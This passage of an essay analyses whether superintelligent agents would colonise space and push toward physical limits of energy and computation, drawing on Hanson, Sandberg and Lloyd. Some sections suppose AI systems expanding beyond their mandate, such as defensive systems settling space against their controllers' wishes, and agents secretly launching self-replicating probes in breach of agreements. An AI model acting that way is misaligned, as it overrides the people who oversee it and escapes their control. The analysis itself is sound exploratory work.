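where R(*s*) is what the colony can put into seeds after *s* years, C is what one seed takes to build and launch, and A(*x*) is how many seeds must set out for one to survive a flight of *x*.

The settlers at the very front will be those whose way of living solves this problem:

maximise *x*/*T*, subject to G ≥ 1.

Lineages at the frontier cover the greatest distance per generation, counting the years spent at each stop, while leaving on average at least one surviving descendant per colony. A lineage that leaves fewer dies out, while one that leaves more could usually give up some of the surplus to launch sooner or fly further, and any branch that did so would pull ahead and become the new front. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

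Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and 63% of them die every ten light years, so that A(*x*) = e^(*x*/10). Suppose also that a colony grows quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Longest flight with one expected survivor | Flight time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 23 light years | 46 years | 0.24*c* |
| 100 | 1,000 | 69 light years | 138 years | 0.29*c* |
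| 200 | 100,000 | 115 light years | 230 years | 0.27*c* |

Of these three kinds of settler, the ones that leave after 100 years lead the expansion. Those that leave earlier launch too few seeds to go far, while those that leave later stay in place as their growth slows. Suppose a colony uses nine tenths of its resources for something it enjoys and launches 100 seeds instead of 1,000 after 100 years. Its descendants can sustain flights of only 46 light years and an average speed of 0.24*c*. After 10,000 years they are 500 light years behind settlers with no such interests, who have already passed through the space ahead of them.

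The frontier also selects for traits other than speed. Hanson calculates that, if the danger per light year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far, so settlers would put enormous effort into making seeds tougher. They would be endlessly patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the advancing wave. They would also be nearly risk-neutral, because a behaviour shared by thousands of widely separated seeds can survive the loss of almost all of them. Developers might train an AI system to be risk-averse or to discount the distant future, but if its descendants could vary, the ones at the frontier would tend to lose both traits.

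None of this guarantees travel close to the speed of light. If the seeds in the example flew at 0.99*c* instead of 0.5*c*, with the same numbers and losses, the wave would advance at only 0.41*c*, because it would be paused at colonies for 100 of every 170 years. Top speed matters much more when the hops are long.

The selection effect also gives little reason to expect that a superintelligence would turn matter into computation near the physical limits. Settlers at Hanson's frontier take whatever supports fast growth and move on. Enclosing a star or extracting its mass may take too long to be worthwhile. Hanson compares the settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Slower settlers with different tastes might come later and use the rest, though he didn't model them in detail. He notes that if a second wave from the same origin moved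 at less than 79% of the speed of the first, it would at any given time have covered less than half the volume the first had.

### What the selection effect needs

Hanson explicitly assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that each colony is independent enough to act on its own values. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in systems that no one has reached yet, so each system goes to the first seed to land there. Finally, he assumes that the process runs for enough generations for the fastest lineages to separate from the rest.

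Human settlers would probably meet the first condition without trying, but a superintelligence might not. It could give every probe the same goals and have each one compare its code with several stored copies before building another. Selection cannot act on copies that never differ. The condition about independence could also fail if probes carry a rule that forbids further launches and reliably obey it. Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed, since a police force would have to catch them. This is a good reason to doubt enforcement between strangers, but a weaker one where a single agent designed all the seeds.

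Selection could also act earlier and in the opposite direction. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once their weapons are powerful enough, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. Even if they are right, this selection removes violent civilisations rather than expansive ones, and settling empty star systems quickly harms nobody who could retaliate. It also takes place before the colonies separate. Afterwards, a restrained civilisation would have to keep every colony restrained, and Sagan and Newman accept that the peaceful disposition must hold "with very high precision" for every state and individual.

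### A race between two groups

Selection takes many generations, but rivalry can matter from the first launch. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time, each trying to claim as much of the universe as it can. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources gets everything, because it sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its extra energy to make them faster.

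A small advantage in resources is enough to arrive first. Suppose one group owns 51% of a solar system's usable mass and another owns 49%. Each makes 20% of the system's usable mass into probes and turns the rest of its share into energy. By Sandberg's formula γ = 1/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of a group's mass that it makes into probes, the richer group reaches γ = 2.55 and the poorer 2.45, or speeds of 0.920*c* and 0.913*c*. The richer group's probes reach every destination first, and at a distance of a million light years they arrive about 8,300 years earlier.

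Over a million light years, a probe travelling at 0.999*c* arrives about 9,000 years before one travelling at 0.99*c*. A lone agent would have little reason to care about that difference, but if a rival is aiming at the same galaxy, the difference may determine who owns it. Competition therefore makes premise 3 more plausible at speeds above 0.99*c*.

The weaker group can concentrate on a few attractive targets and send fewer, faster probes to them. If the richer group finds out, it can do the same and still win, although it will then miss some of its other targets for a while. So the weaker group has good reason to hide its plans or choose its targets at random. Dust and heat also limit how much the richer group can gain from its wealth. Once both groups launch probes as fast as the probes can survive, neither has an advantage in speed, and more resources only allow more attempts. Sandberg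 compares the probes to lottery tickets. A group in this position may sensibly launch probes that will very probably fail, because it needs only one to arrive.

Rivalry also interferes with long preparation. If two rational groups each waited for better engines until they reached technological maturity, the richer group would win. The poorer group can foresee this, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret. The richer group then has a reason to watch for such launches or to send some probes as a precaution.

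### Gathering nearby resources first

Sandberg also gives a case in which the weaker group wins openly. Two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. Group 1 holds 80% of a solar system's resources, puts them all into the journey, travels at 0.83*c* and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 can manage only 0.55*c* and would arrive after 361 years, so instead of racing it spreads outwards at that speed and collects the resources it finds, assumed to be 0.004 solar systems' worth per cubic light year.

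The volume group 2 controls grows with the cube of time. After *t* years it has gathered (4π/3) × 0.004 × (0.55*t*)³ solar systems, which is about 0.35 after five years and nearly five after twelve. To find the speed this allows, Sandberg uses γ = 1 + E/M, where E is the mass a group turns into energy and M is the total mass of its probes. For simplicity, he assumes that building the probes uses none of the group's resources. The speeds he gives for the two groups imply that M is about the mass of one solar system, so converting five solar systems into energy brings group 2's probes to γ ≈ 6, or between 98% and 99% of light speed. The remaining flight takes a little under 203 years, and group 2 arrives after 214 years in all, 26 years ahead of group 1. It would lose this lead if it gathered for less than seven years, because its probes would be too slow, or for more than 40, because they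 would leave too late.

Neither group starts with a whole solar system to make into probes, but correcting for this doesn't change which group wins. If we count the probes' mass, group 1 can send only about 0.45 of a solar system at 0.83*c*. After twelve years of gathering, group 2 could launch the same mass at more than 0.99*c*.

The example allows group 2 no time to build anything with what it collects. Sandberg recognises that construction time could defeat the strategy, and cites an estimate of about 40 years from his work with Armstrong. With that delay, group 2 would arrive after roughly 255 years and lose. The same delay wouldn't matter in a race of two million light years, where group 1's flight would take 2.4 million years, so the strategy suits long journeys best. Group 1 also made a mistake, because it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby sites, taken them first and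 then set off with an even greater advantage.

An agent that wants distant galaxies has an instrumental reason to take the systems around its home first for their resources, even if it has no rival and doesn't want those systems for themselves. This gathering is useful only up to a point. The energy a fleet needs is proportional to γ − 1, so the radius an agent has to harvest grows only as the cube root of γ − 1. Even to reach γ = 100 million, far beyond what any probe made of ordinary matter could survive, it would need a region only 464 times as wide as for γ = 2.

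### Whether expansion burns up what it gains

Hanson and Sandberg reach opposite conclusions about how much expansion wastes. In Hanson's model, each frontier colony puts nearly everything it can quickly gather into seeds, and all but one of those seeds die. Sandberg finds that powering the expansion takes a very small share of the resources within reach. By his formula, one solar system's mass would be enough to launch more than five million kilograms of probes at γ = 3.7 towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe.

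Sandberg traces the difference to the length of the hops. With flights of 69 light years, as in the example above, settlers need about 1,450 generations to cross 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. Each generation spends its resources again, and selection can remove those who hold some back. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan fills the space in only two or three generations, which leaves little opportunity for selection.

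In Hanson's model, however, the settlers choose the hop length *x*, and they choose short flights only if long ones kill too many seeds. In the example, a flight of a million light years would require e^100,000 seeds for one to survive, which is impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that in the thin dust between galaxies, 40 probes are enough for even the furthest targets. With that survival rate, the best strategy under Hanson's condition is one very long flight at the highest safe speed. A colony could then launch far more seeds than it needs, but the extra seeds could go no further and hardly any faster. The two models are therefore compatible, and differ mainly in the death rate of probes per light year. Hanson's may be right inside a galaxy, where dust is thicker and useful stops are close together, and Sandberg's between galaxies.

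Competition can increase waste even in Sandberg's case. Suppose two rivals want the same prize, worth V to each, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends, as in a lottery. If one spends *a* and the other *b*, the first expects to gain *a*V/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. Each does best by spending V/4 when the other does the same, so together they spend half the value of the prize. With ten rivals the share is 90%. But rivals can spend only what they already have, so two groups that share one solar system and compete for billions of galaxies can waste only the solar system, a tiny fraction of the prize. They would waste much more if they met again on equal terms at every star and raced for the next.

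### Whether a claim would hold

Both models assume that whoever arrives first keeps what it finds. Sandberg defends this assumption by arguing that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy its own resources if it is about to lose them. An invader would then use up a fleet and gain nothing, so invasion makes sense only for an attacker with some aim other than resources.

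The defender's threat to burn its resources is weaker than it sounds. A defender that expects to lose everything gives up nothing by burning them, but an invader can offer to leave it a tenth. The defender would then prefer surrender to destruction, and an invader that knows this will attack. For the threat to work, the defender has to commit itself beforehand, perhaps with devices that destroy the resources automatically whatever the invader offers. It also has to destroy them quickly. Stars radiate away their mass far too slowly, so a defender without a much faster method would leave most of its galaxy to the invader. And if the attacker mainly wants to be rid of a rival, burning the resources helps it achieve that.

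The difficulty of attacking over such distances provides better support. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who imagined a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with one civilisation using all its stars and the best technology physics allows. Lasers give no warning, and a galaxy's worth of them might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attackers would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but would almost never hit habitats that keep changing course.

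Projectiles can steer as they approach, but they are slower than light. At 90% of light speed over that distance, the defenders could have more than 250,000 years' warning, and they would need only to push each projectile slightly off course. The warning falls to about 25,000 years at 99% of light speed and 2,500 years at 99.9%, which still seems ample.

Invading ships have the hardest task because they must stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge, who explains that invaders can't count on finding anything at their destination to slow them down, so they must carry their own braking fuel. Wiblin adds that their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years as they slowed, and they would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby. He concludes that even an agent that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by converting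 and defending its own galaxy than by invading the next.

This is one researcher's reasoning from known physics, and nobody can test it. If it is right, it affects premise 4 in two opposite ways. The first to settle a galaxy probably keeps it, so anyone who wants galaxies has a strong reason to get there first. But a contented agent has no need to compete, because its neighbours can't take its home galaxy even if they take everything else. The ease of defence therefore weakens the claim that reluctant agents must expand to protect themselves. It doesn't weaken the selection effect, since the space beyond the contented agents still goes to those who want it.

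Only prepared defenders have the advantage. Wiblin stresses that a civilisation around one star, on planets with predictable orbits, is extremely vulnerable. A newly landed probe is even weaker. A probe travelling at 0.99*c* would reach a star ten light years away about a year before one travelling at 0.9*c*. The second arrival would find a few small machines on an asteroid, perhaps decades away from having a swarm of collectors around the star, and might well destroy them. In a distant galaxy, the first arrival could have thousands of years to prepare. "First come, first served" is therefore a better assumption about distant galaxies than about nearby stars, and it is weakest in the Solar System, where every contest would begin.

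### An early lead in the Solar System

Recent writing on first-mover advantage deals mainly with this early stage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers a country that uses its lead in AI to take the resources of the Solar System. Because so little of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, these resources could increase output a billionfold. The country might then dominate all the others without attacking anyone.

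Davidson leaves open whether the contest would be winner-takes-all. A country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of the resources in space, which wouldn't enlarge its lead but could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Without expansion into space, the others would eventually catch up, because technology has limits and they can copy the leader's discoveries. But if the leader takes 90% of the Solar System before they catch up, they can later match its technology but not its share of matter and energy.

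Self-replicating industry could make the contest much more lopsided. Two countries that start together and grow at the same rate keep their original proportions, but if one starts earlier, its advantage depends on how many times its machines double before the other begins. With machines that double every year, a five-year head start gives it 32 times as much industry and about 97% of any common stock of material that the two use up together. With machines that double every month, a one-year head start gives it 4,096 times as much industry and more than 99.9% of the stock. The leader could also build its solar collectors closer to the Sun, where they would block its rivals' sunlight. But machines that double monthly are hard to hide for long, and a rival that noticed in time could attack them or demand a share.

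*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a quick draft posted online, describes a scenario with several superintelligences, some of which try to protect people from the others. Companies, police forces or governments might control the protective systems, and settling space might be outside their mandate or against their wishes. The draft argues that these systems could have to expand anyway to do their job. They would then be expanding without wanting to, because a defender limited to the Earth's share of sunlight couldn't hold out indefinitely against an attacker with the rest of the Sun's output. While the attacker is still small, the defender could instead stop it from building anything, but that requires permission to act early and good surveillance of the whole Solar System.

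Current plans for data centres in orbit show this pressure only faintly. Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital computing company Starcloud, predicts in an interview with Murphy in *Forecast 2050* that computing will be the biggest driver of the space economy over the next 25 years, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, and that companies will turn to the resources of the Moon and then the asteroids within 20 to 30 years. Such companies compete to be early, and the Belfer Center observes that the few existing rules for space, such as the Outer Space Treaty, date from an era when only governments could get there. But the companies have an ordinary motive, which is to sell computing, and they can stop if it isn't profitable. They don't yet build copies of themselves or compete for a limited supply of sunlight. It is also in dispute whether the plans will work. Lauren Tokos, in a June 2026 article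 for Brookings, treats the "feasibility gap" of orbital data centres as a governance risk in itself. The plans are evidence that demand for computing can push industry into space, which is closer to premise 1 than to premise 4.

### Sharing instead of racing

A singleton escapes most of these pressures. It has no rivals to race, so it can prepare for as long as it likes, and it can send out probes that all follow the same rules, or send no probes. Several rival systems could get some of the same benefits by agreeing on shares of the available resources. Whether they would agree depends partly on the shape of their utility functions.

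Suppose two agents have an even chance of winning all 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the loser gets nothing. If utility is proportional to resources, each agent will demand at least half the galaxies to give up the race. If utility is ln(1 + R), where R is the number of solar systems, winning everything has a utility of 49.0 and the gamble has an expected utility of 24.5. A guaranteed 45 billion systems, less than half of one galaxy, has the same utility as the gamble. Two agents with this utility function would both prefer an enormous range of deals to racing. An agent with a goal that can be fully satisfied would settle for a few dozen systems.

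Two agents with open-ended goals find it harder to reach a deal. A deal saves them only what they would lose by competing, and Sandberg's results imply that the race uses up very little. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each will demand at least 60% of the universe. Those demands add up to 120%, and the saving on probes is far too small to make up the difference. A risk of war at home could make a deal possible. If racing also brings a 20% chance of a war that destroys them both, each expects only 48% from racing, and they can agree on half each. In Sandberg's fully visible race, the poorer group has no chance of winning, so it can bargain only if it can threaten to wreck the other's launchers.

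An agreement also has to survive changes in power. Davidson describes 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks this may not deter them, because a bloc could share an ideology, have a government that prevents further splits, or use AI to make binding promises. Superintelligent systems might be better than people at making such promises. They could inspect each other's code, or build the probes together and give them jointly written goals, so that neither side had to trust the other after launch.

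Agents would have to agree on ground rules early. Sandberg warns that coordination becomes impossible over large distances, so agents that lose contact without good rules in place could waste a great deal. A probe that left ten years ago at 0.99*c* can hardly be recalled, since a radio message takes about 990 years to catch up with it. If each probe needs to weigh only a few kilograms, a party that signs an agreement and secretly launches one would be hard to catch.

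If rivals enforce their agreement everywhere and permanently, they have together become a singleton, but their agreement needn't reduce expansion. If one party wants a quiet galaxy and the other wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can, the obvious deal gives the first party its galaxy and the second the other 20 billion galaxies. The universe would stay empty only if every party preferred that and they prevented secret launches for as long as anyone could make them. If the chance that someone succeeds in secretly launching a self-replicating probe is one in a million each year, the chance that nobody does so in ten million years is about one in 22,000.

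## Which limits of energy and computation an agent would approach

An agent that controlled a galaxy could surround the stars with collectors and use their light, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme. This would leave almost all of the galaxy's energy unused, because a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its life. An agent close to the physical limit on energy would take the stars apart to use more of their mass.

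### Energy from stars and black holes

Stars release little energy for their mass because fusing hydrogen into helium turns only 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy, and because a star like the Sun fuses little more than a tenth of its hydrogen before it dies. An agent that fused all of the hydrogen in reactors would get about seven times as much energy.

Black holes can release far more energy. Gas that spirals towards one heats up and shines before it crosses the horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing escapes. Ord writes that 5.7% of the gas's mass escapes as energy, which is the figure for a black hole that doesn't rotate. At the maximum spin that general relativity allows, gas can orbit closer in before it falls, and the share rises to 42%.

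A spinning black hole stores energy in its rotation. The ergosphere is the region just outside its horizon, where the hole drags space around so strongly that nothing can stand still. In 1969, the physicist Roger Penrose pointed out that an object could split in two there, with one piece falling into the hole on an orbit that has negative energy as measured from far away. The other piece then leaves with more energy than the whole object brought in, and the hole spins more slowly. A magnetic field around the hole can also extract its rotational energy through electric currents, and many astronomers think this process powers the jets of quasars.

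None of these methods can extract the energy in the hole's irreducible mass. For a hole with maximum spin, this is 1/√2 of the total, or 71%, which leaves 29% to extract. Getting all of that would be difficult. *On the single versus the repetitive Penrose process* (2024) gives the efficiency of a single split as 14.5%, measured against the energy of the incoming object, and shows that repeating the process doesn't produce the same gain each time. *The role of the irreducible mass in repetitive Penrose energy extraction processes* (Ruffini et al., 2024) follows a series of splits in which each incoming object had 1% of the hole's initial mass. Each piece that the hole captured added much more to the hole's irreducible mass than the escaping piece carried away in energy. The extraction stopped while the hole was still spinning, and most of the rotational energy it had lost had been converted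 into irreducible mass.

In theory, even a black hole's irreducible mass eventually escapes as Hawking radiation. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) gives a lifetime of 2 × 10⁶⁷ years for a hole with the Sun's mass. Lifetime grows with the cube of the mass, so smaller holes radiate much more power. By the same formula, a hole of seven billion kilograms would last about a million years and release an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, somewhat more than humanity uses. It would also be about 80 times smaller than a proton, and nobody knows how to make one or add mass to it.

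| Source of energy | Share of mass released | Multiple of starlight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight over a star's life | 0.07% | 1 | Observed |
| Fusing all of a star's hydrogen | 0.5% | 7 | Established physics, no power plant yet |
| Gas falling into a hole without spin | 5.7% | 84 | Established physics |
| Rotation of a hole with maximum spin | up to 29% | 430 | Established in theory, full yield doubtful |
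| Gas falling into a hole with maximum spin | up to 42% | 620 | Established in theory |
| Hawking radiation | up to 100% | 1,500 | Never observed from a black hole |

An agent with an open-ended need for energy therefore has good reason to use black holes. Switching from starlight to black holes could multiply its supply by several hundred, as much as gaining several hundred more galaxies would. But if it already converts 42% of the mass to energy, perfect conversion would multiply its supply by only another factor of 2.4 and might require machinery that is impossible to build.

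Sandberg and colleagues estimate that black holes within range of a launch at 0.99*c* contain only 3% as much mass as stars, so the existing black holes wouldn't be enough and the agent would have to bring the stars to them. In a passage on moving whole galaxies, they sketch a way to steer stars. A huge mirror beside a star would make the star's own light push it slightly off course. Within a few million years, that push could arrange close passes with other stars, whose gravity would provide most of the remaining change in course. Because steering is so slow, an agent that wants its energy within a thousand years would do better with collectors.

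About 85% of the mass within that range is dark matter, and physicists don't know what it consists of. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an agent might get energy from it by making its particles annihilate one another. They consider dark energy unusable in principle.

### Separate limits on speed, memory and heat

Physics sets separate limits on how fast a computer can run, how much it can store and how little heat it can give off, so a machine can be close to one limit and far from the others.

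The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. A computer performs an operation by changing from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a time of at least

*t* = *h*/4E,

where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the machine's average energy above the lowest it can have. A machine can switch back and forth between two states at this rate, but a long sequence of different states takes at least *h*/2E per step. Adding one joule to a computer can therefore add at most about 3 × 10³³ such steps per second. The machine has to contain this energy but needn't use it up.

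The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħ*c* ln 2)

bits, where ħ is *h*/2π. For one kilogram in a sphere with a volume of one litre, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Black holes reach the bound, while ordinary matter and radiation fall far short of it.

The limit on heat is Landauer's minimum for each erased bit.

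*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that Margolus and Levitin's result doesn't by itself restrict how fast a computer can work. Jordan designed a quantum computer whose successive states largely overlap, so it passes through only a few fully distinguishable states however many operations it performs. Its operations per second per joule grow in proportion to the length of the computation. Jordan argues that speed is still limited if there is a maximum density at which a machine can pack its bits, because an operation on two neighbouring bits takes at least as long as a signal needs to pass between them. Whether his design could work despite noise is an open question.

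### One kilogram in one litre

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass became usable energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This figure uses Margolus and Levitin's faster rate, for switching between two states; a long sequence of different states would take twice as long. Lloyd estimated the computer's memory at 2 × 10³¹ bits by counting the states available to light with that much energy in one litre. The light would have a temperature of about 600 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares the machine's memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

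The machine would also have to remove its errors. Lloyd calculates that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would require a flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's entire output, through a machine the size of a milk carton. He concludes that the computer would have to run below the maximum speed that the laws of physics allow.

Lloyd also considers a computer that leaves its matter intact. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the computer would reach about a fifty-billionth of Lloyd's limit on speed, at 10⁴⁰ operations per second, and about a two-millionth of his limit on memory, at 10²⁵ bits. He therefore thinks the limit on memory may be easier to approach than the limit on speed.

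Present hardware is very far from all of these figures. Reilly and Lloyd put the combined speed of the world's electronic computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, so the kilogram of ordinary matter would be 10¹⁹ times faster. They estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, which is roughly 35,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

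The efficiency gap matters to an agent deciding whether to expand, because closing it would add as much computation as acquiring 35,000 more stars. If the agent also got 430 times as much energy from each star, the combined gain would equal that from 15 million more stars.

Living cells show that much smaller losses are possible. Reilly and Lloyd count the making or breaking of a chemical bond as one operation, which takes about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, only 55 times the Landauer limit. The comparison is loose because a cell can't run an arbitrary program this way, but it makes a large improvement on transistors seem likely.

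### Why the limits conflict

An agent that surrounds the Sun with computers has to radiate away all the energy it takes in. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) shows that the relevant temperature for such a machine is that of its outer surface, not of the space around it. Cooler computers can erase more bits per joule, but they need more surface to radiate the same power, because the power radiated per square metre is proportional to the fourth power of the surface's temperature.

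The table below applies this to a sphere that uses all of the Sun's light and has a mass of one kilogram per square metre. The figures use the simple Landauer formula and exclude other losses.

| Surface temperature | Erasures per second | Time for light to cross | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ | 29 minutes | 2.6 times Mercury |
| 100 K | 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.4 hours | 12 times the Earth |
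| 30 K | 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ | 2 days | 4.6 times Jupiter |
| 10 K | 4.2 × 10⁴⁸ | 18 days | a third of the Sun |

Cutting the temperature to a third allows three times as many erasures but takes 81 times as much material. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) estimates that a typical sphere could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second and describes the returns to larger spheres as strongly diminishing. An agent with limited material would stop cooling well above the temperature of space. It might use the remaining material to build collectors around other stars, which would bring in more energy per kilogram.

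The table also shows that signals take longer to cross larger computers. This delay matters little for a billion separate simulations, because each can run in its own small part of the sphere. But if each step of a calculation needs the previous step's result from the opposite side of the sphere, the coldest sphere in the table can complete only about 20 steps per year.

For step-by-step calculations, a smaller machine is better. Lloyd points out that dividing a fixed amount of energy among more parts leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged, because each part runs more slowly. Concentrating the energy makes each step faster. In his one-kilogram, one-litre computer, a bit can flip about ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine. If an agent compressed that kilogram into a black hole, a signal could cross in about the time it takes to flip a bit. The total number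 of operations per second would be the same, but the memory would shrink to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

A one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and the agent would have to read the answer from its radiation. Reilly and Lloyd doubt that this could work. The hole performs far more operations than the number of errors it can store, so its error rate would have to be below roughly one in 10¹⁵. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, the limit is about one in 10⁷⁶. Unscrambling the radiation might also take an impossibly long calculation. An agent may therefore find black holes more useful as sources of energy than as computers.

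### Saving energy by running slowly

In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any calculation reversibly. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies the final answer, and then runs its steps backwards to return to its original state. Afterwards, only the memory holding the answer remains in use.

A reversible computer still has to erase the errors it makes, which takes energy. If one operation in ten billion goes wrong at random, Reilly and Lloyd's formula gives about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits of disorder per operation, so the machine can perform almost 300 million operations for each bit it has to erase. However low the error rate is, the number of erasures grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, so reversible computation reduces the need for energy but does not eliminate it.

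There is also a form of friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that in the most realistic models of reversible computers, the entropy that each operation produces is inversely proportional to the time it takes. A computer that runs half as fast wastes half as much per operation. But if errors occur at a constant rate in time, a slower operation leaves more time for them. The total for an operation that takes time *t* has the form

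*a*/*t* + *bt*,

which is smallest when *t* = √(*a*/*b*).

Suppose friction produces one bit of entropy when an operation takes a nanosecond, and errors add one bit every 1,000 seconds. The machine then gets the most operations from each unit of negentropy by performing one per millisecond. This is a million times slower than one per nanosecond, but yields 500,000 times as many operations per unit. Bennett and colleagues add that this speed is best only if negentropy is the agent's limiting resource. An agent with plenty of energy and few machines should run them faster.

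Running slowly also saves energy in an ordinary computer that erases its bits. Sandberg and colleagues consider a machine of fixed size with a fixed store of energy. If it uses a ten-thousandth of the power, its surface has a tenth of the absolute temperature, and it erases bits at a thousandth of the rate. The energy lasts 10,000 times as long, so the machine erases ten times as many bits in total. This works as long as the machine stays warmer than its surroundings, which is one reason some writers expect agents to wait for a colder universe.

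### Which limit suits which goal

An agent that needs quick answers, for example to steer a habitat away from an incoming projectile, should build compact, hot machines even though they waste energy. It would come closest to the maximum number of operations per second. An agent that wants the greatest total computation and doesn't mind when it happens should build large, cool, mostly reversible machines and run them slowly for as long as its energy lasts. It would use the most productive energy sources available but never approach the maximum speed.

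Converting matter into energy may be a mistake for an agent that wants a large memory. Suppose the pi system has to keep every digit it computes. At one bit per nucleus, a kilogram of matter stores 10²⁵ bits, or about 3 × 10²⁴ decimal digits. Even if computing each bit took a million erasures at room temperature, filling the kilogram would use 3 × 10¹⁰ joules, less than a millionth of its mass-energy. The system should therefore turn almost all its matter into memory. Dropping stars into black holes would destroy far more storage than the extra energy could fill.

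If the goal only requires the system to compute each digit once, it can reuse its memory for new digits. Energy is then the scarce resource, so the system has reason to convert as much of a galaxy's matter into energy as it can. If the goal also requires the system to keep the digits, it has reason to preserve that matter for memory instead.

Which limits an agent would approach also depends on its circumstances. Hanson's fast settlers would leave most of a star's mass behind because extracting it would delay them, but an agent that is sure of keeping its galaxy can use the same mass over billions of years.

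Investing in efficiency has one advantage over investing in speed of travel, because the agent has to invent a better circuit only once, while a faster probe takes more energy at every launch. If the agent's utility is proportional to its computation, it should be willing to use up to half its resources on research that is sure to double its efficiency, and up to about 1% on research that is sure to improve it by 1%. For an agent with 20 billion galaxies, 1% is 200 million galaxies, so premise 3 is very plausible for improvements in design. It is less plausible where each small gain requires a large amount of extra material, as with colder spheres.

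### Whether more computation is always worth having

This assumes that the agent has a use for the computation. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and that an agent's capacity to process and store information is a good measure of how much value it can create. That measure is much better for some goals than for others.

Suppose an agent looks for the best design by testing every combination of yes-or-no features. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so 10³⁰ times more computation lets it handle only

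log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 100

more features. If it could search 150 features before, it can now search 250. A quantum computer would do better, because the best general method of quantum search doubles the work only with every two added features, but the gain would still be just 200.

The ability to search a hundred more features could still determine whether an agent achieves its goal. If finding the cure for a disease requires a search of 200 bits, an agent that can manage only 150 will fail, and one that can manage 250 will succeed. Once it has the cure, 10³⁰ times more computation would not help with that goal. A superintelligence would also look for methods that avoid testing every possibility, and a better method could help more than any amount of hardware.

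For other tasks, such as multiplying matrices by the ordinary method, the work grows more slowly, as the cube of the problem's size, so 10³⁰ times as much computation handles a problem 10¹⁰ times as large. If the value of an outcome under an agent's final goal is proportional to the number of minds or simulations the agent runs, and each requires the same amount of work, the same increase in computation multiplies the value by 10³⁰. Such a goal gives an agent the strongest reason to approach the limits of computation, because the agent values the computation itself.

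An agent that wants paperclips or a safe city needs computation mainly to plan. It can divide its resources between planning and carrying out the plan. Suppose it has a total of B units, uses *p* of them on planning, and loses a share *k*/*p* of what the rest could achieve because its plan is imperfect. Its result is

(1 − *k*/*p*)(B − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = √(*k*B). If B is 10⁵⁰ and *k* is 10²⁰, the agent should use 10³⁵ units on planning. This is only one part in 10¹⁵ of what it has. If its resources then grow by a factor of 10³⁰, it should plan only 10¹⁵ times as much, and the share that goes to planning falls to one part in 10³⁰.

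The exact numbers depend on how quickly planning improves the result, but the pattern holds whenever the benefits of planning diminish this fast. Premise 2 can then be true of matter but false of computation. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might fill every reachable galaxy with them, using most of its matter for steel wire and running a modest number of computers.

### Plans that are good enough

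An agent may also stop improving its plans. A superintelligence whose only goal is to run a country's railways might, after some planning, have the trains running within a second of the best possible timetable. Another year of calculation might save a hundredth of a second, but building the computers for it would take energy from the trains. The agent stops because further planning would make the service worse. It needn't be a satisficer, since it can reach this point without a target for punctuality.

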